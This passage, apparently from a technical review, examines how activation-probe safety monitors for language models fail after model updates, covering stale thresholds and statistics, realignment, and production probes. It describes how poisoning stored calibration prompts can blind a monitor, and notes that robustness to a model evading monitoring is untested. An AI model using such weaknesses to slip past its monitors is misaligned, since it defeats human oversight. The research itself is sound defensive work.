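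AUROC does not change when every score shifts by the same amount (see the first section). If harmless scores are Gaussian, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Real updates also change the spread. Shire and Kim examined 63 cases from the second group of updates, which included several layers per update. In 57 of them, the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores together predicted the change in false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

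The same two numbers provide a check that needs no new labels. If the harmless prompts kept from calibration now have mean score m and standard deviation s, the estimated false-positive rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − m)/s)

Shire and Kim compared checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They called a combination damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 1.9% of the damaged combinations. The estimate flagged 91.8% of them and correctly passed 89.8% of the undamaged ones. Counting how many stored prompts exceeded the threshold after the update worked about as well.

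General measures of similarity can also miss the problem. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer on linear CKA, a standard comparison of two sets of activations, although the false-positive rate had tripled. In another experiment, Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, and the average harmless activation moved by 51 units in standardized coordinates. The shift had a cosine of 0.04 with the probe's direction, so it moved the average about 2 units along the probe, enough to contribute to a large rise in false positives. Fine-tuning on general instructions moved the average by 29 units, almost none of it along the probe.

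Duan disagrees with Shire and Kim about how often updates damage the ranking itself. Shire and Kim do not explain the disagreement, but the two studies used different models, data and token positions, and Shire and Kim also selected an unusually strong L2 penalty. When Shire and Kim replaced it with the software's default, the worst loss of AUROC at any layer grew from 0.106 to 0.157. This fits the earlier finding that weakly penalized probes rely more on quiet directions, where a small change in the activations can have a large effect on the score.

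### Means, variances and whitening matrices can go stale

A monitor that standardizes its input stores a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate. Like the probe's weights, these are estimates from the old model, so an update can make them wrong. For a linear probe, outdated means only shift every score by the same amount, but outdated standard deviations can also alter the ranking, because they change how much each coordinate affects the score.

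Shire and Kim tested this by re-estimating the stored statistics in the nine cases of the first group, which cover seven updates. The table compares the results with those from resetting only the threshold.

| Repair | False-positive rate, multiple of the 1% target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored harmless prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Re-estimate means and standard deviations on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
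| Re-estimate them on traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

Re-estimating the statistics on ordinary traffic fails because the original statistics came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose harmless scores average −2 and harmful ones +2, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts. Centering on harmless traffic moves the harmless average from −2 to 0, so about 37% of harmless prompts exceed the same threshold, even if the model has not changed. The new statistics therefore have to come from the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the old ones.

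Nonlinear probes can be more sensitive than linear ones when a monitor moves to a different model. Bakker and Louizos moved a small neural network that takes anchor angles as input between models. Using the source model's statistics gave an average AUROC of 0.577 on BeaverTails, and using statistics from the target model's anchors raised it to 0.765. The same switch changed the AUROC of linear anchor probes by only about 0.01. Updates to a single model seem to affect nonlinear probes less, since a neural network in Shire and Kim's tests drifted about as much as the linear probe.

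A whitening matrix should be more fragile than a list of standard deviations, because it magnifies low-variance directions and depends on their exact orientation. For example, the 4,096 directions of the earlier Mahalanobis detector might include one with a standard deviation of 100 and another with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an update rotates the activations by 1° in the plane of those two directions, variance from the first raises the second's standard deviation from 0.1 to about 1.75. Because the old matrix still divides by 0.1, the second direction's average contribution to the squared distance rises from 1 to about 305, and a 5% false-positive rate becomes roughly 50%. Standardization would have the same problem if the two directions were individual coordinates, but whitening also divides by the small standard deviations of directions that combine correlated coordinates.

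Neither study tested a stale whitening matrix in a monitor. The closest experiment is Shire and Kim's test of CORAL with shrinkage, which whitens the new activations and then gives them the old covariance. They predicted that CORAL would perform almost the same as re-estimating means and standard deviations in at least five of seven updates, but the results did not support this. They tested CORAL as a repair for a linear probe, so the results give little evidence of how quickly a Mahalanobis detector would fail.

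### Realigning the activations

A developer can keep the old monitor and map the new activations back to the old ones. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fits a matrix that approximately converts each new activation into the old one, and applies the frozen probe to the result. This works only if the update moved the signal without erasing it. Probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the signal usually survived.

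Realignment repaired all 111 of the 216 tested combinations that needed it, though the standard was lenient. According to Shire and Kim, a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the probe's AUROC above 0.70.

Shire and Kim also checked whether realignment restores the threshold, fitting A by ridge regression and, separately, as a pure rotation. AUROC was high in every case after realignment, but it was already high before it. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, including nine fine-tuned models, and in 13 of the 27 with a rotation.

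One possible reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If realigned scores had 20% less spread, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts would flag only 0.2%. A rotation avoids this error because it preserves lengths. With either method, the developer needs to measure the false-positive rate afterwards.

Resetting the threshold is simpler if the monitor still ranks prompts well on the new model. It requires only running the old harmless prompts through the new model once, but an attacker must not be able to alter those prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless prompts sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose above every harmless score and the monitor caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

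### Probes in production

Production probes do more than take one weighted sum, because harmful content can occupy a small part of a long conversation. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token conversation score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005, which is below any useful threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that probes that average over tokens generalized poorly from short training prompts to long ones, and that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts would have required more than ten times the resources for similar results.

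To solve this, they changed how the probe combines tokens. The probe first passes each token's activation from a middle layer of Gemini through a small neural network. One version then takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. Another computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the largest. Taking a maximum stops harmless text from diluting the signal, but in longer texts a harmless token is more likely to score high.

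Long inputs hurt existing probes more than any other shift, and the new designs largely fixed this. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained partly unsolved, even with varied training data, and the designs did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts. Kramár and colleagues also had a language model review inputs with intermediate scores. Sending it 8% of inputs gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. They report that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. This setup uses two thresholds, so an update that shifted the scores could change both the errors and the number of inputs sent for review.

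Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe reads several layers of Reflection AI's Beam-501B. It normalizes each layer's activation with RMSNorm before projecting it to fewer dimensions, so layers with large-norm activations cannot dominate as they can in the joined anchor vectors. RMSNorm does not subtract a mean offset, but the learned projection includes a constant that can cancel it. The recurrent part of the probe then carries forward information from earlier in the conversation.

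Harmfulness can also shift within a conversation, as when a harmful request leads to a harmless refusal. A single label for the whole conversation would teach the probe to treat both alike, so Alfano and colleagues labelled more than a million separate passages. When they replayed attacks that people had developed against Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked. A replay cannot measure how attackers would adapt to the probe itself, and neither production study tested robustness to a model that is trying to evade monitoring.
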